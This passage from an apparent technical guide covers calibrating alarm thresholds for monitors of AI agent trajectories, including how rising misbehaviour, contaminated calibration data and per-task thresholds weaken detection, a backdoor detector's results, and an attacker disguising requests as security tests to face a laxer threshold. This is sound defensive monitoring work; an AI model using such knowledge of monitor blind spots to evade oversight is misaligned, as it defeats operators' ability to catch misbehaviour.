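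Stored data are less suitable for agents because the old model chose the actions in each trajectory. The updated model may plan differently or take more steps, so the operator also needs fresh trajectories. Stored data also go out of date as users bring new kinds of work.

Recent live traffic solves that problem but may contain unlabelled misbehaviour. One option is an alarm budget, with a threshold that 1% of all recent trajectories exceed. With the scores in the running example, this works well only while misbehaviour stays rare:

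| Share of trajectories with misbehaviour | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92% | 79% |
| 1% | 0.33% | 67% |
| 5% | Below 0.01% | 20% |

If a monitor's threshold is set to flag a fixed share of all trajectories, the threshold rises as misbehaviour becomes more common, because more trajectories score high, and the monitor becomes less sensitive. For example, when 5% of trajectories are bad, a monitor that flags 1% of all trajectories can catch at most a fifth of the bad ones, however good its probe is.

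Shire and Kim found this effect with a similar method, which keeps the share of traffic above the threshold the same before and after an update. When 1% of prompts were harmful in both periods, the FPR stayed within about 10% of its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the TPR fell to between 21% and 32%. At a harmful share of 25%, the TPR was at most 7%.

A few high-scoring positives can ruin a calibration set. When Shire and Kim added the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The ten prompts used up the entire 1% false-positive allowance, so the threshold moved above every harmless score.

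Removing confirmed misbehaviour from the calibration data helps, but it leaves in the cases the monitor missed. An operator can also have a person review the highest-scoring calibration cases before accepting a higher threshold. With 10,000 trajectories and a 1% target false-positive rate, only about the top 100 affect the threshold, and reading them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours.

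### Separate thresholds by task type

One threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates for different kinds of work, as in the earlier example of a security team's authorised tests. At Gao's 5% false-alarm limit for AgentDojo, the monitor without activations flagged 2.7% of negative cases overall but two of the 14 (14.3%) in the Slack group, where the agent works with a messaging service. With so few cases, this is weak evidence about Slack itself.

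*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a clearer difference for a backdoor detector that doesn't use a probe. The detector measures how often one model accepts text proposed by another, and treats low acceptance as suspicious. Clean inputs had an average acceptance rate of about 0.83 for maths problems and 0.68 for summaries. The detector could still separate clean from triggered inputs on both tasks, but a threshold suited to maths could flag too many harmless summaries.

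Separate thresholds can equalise the false-alarm rates, but this may reduce detection where harmless work looks most suspicious. Suppose that a tenth of harmless trajectories in the running example are security tasks, with scores averaging 1 instead of 0, while misbehaviour averages 3.17 in both kinds of work. All scores have a standard deviation of 1. The table compares one threshold with an overall FPR of 1% and separate thresholds with an FPR of 1% each:

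| Kind of work | One threshold: FPR | One threshold: TPR | Separate thresholds: FPR | Separate thresholds: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.5% | 72% | 1% | 80% |
| Security tasks | 5.6% | 72% | 1% | 44% |

Separate thresholds spare the security team most of its false alarms, but the monitor then misses more than half of the misbehaviour in security tasks. If those tasks are the most dangerous, the operator may prefer to accept more false alarms there. The system also has to identify the task type reliably, because an attacker who can make a request look like a security test would benefit from the higher threshold.

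Each threshold also needs its own calibration data. A 1% FPR target requires at least 299 harmless trajectories per task type, so 20 task types need about 6,000 in total, or about 12,000 if the operator wants 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds meet the target. Rare task types may never have enough trajectories, and the operator would have to group them with similar types or send all their trajectories to a second monitor.
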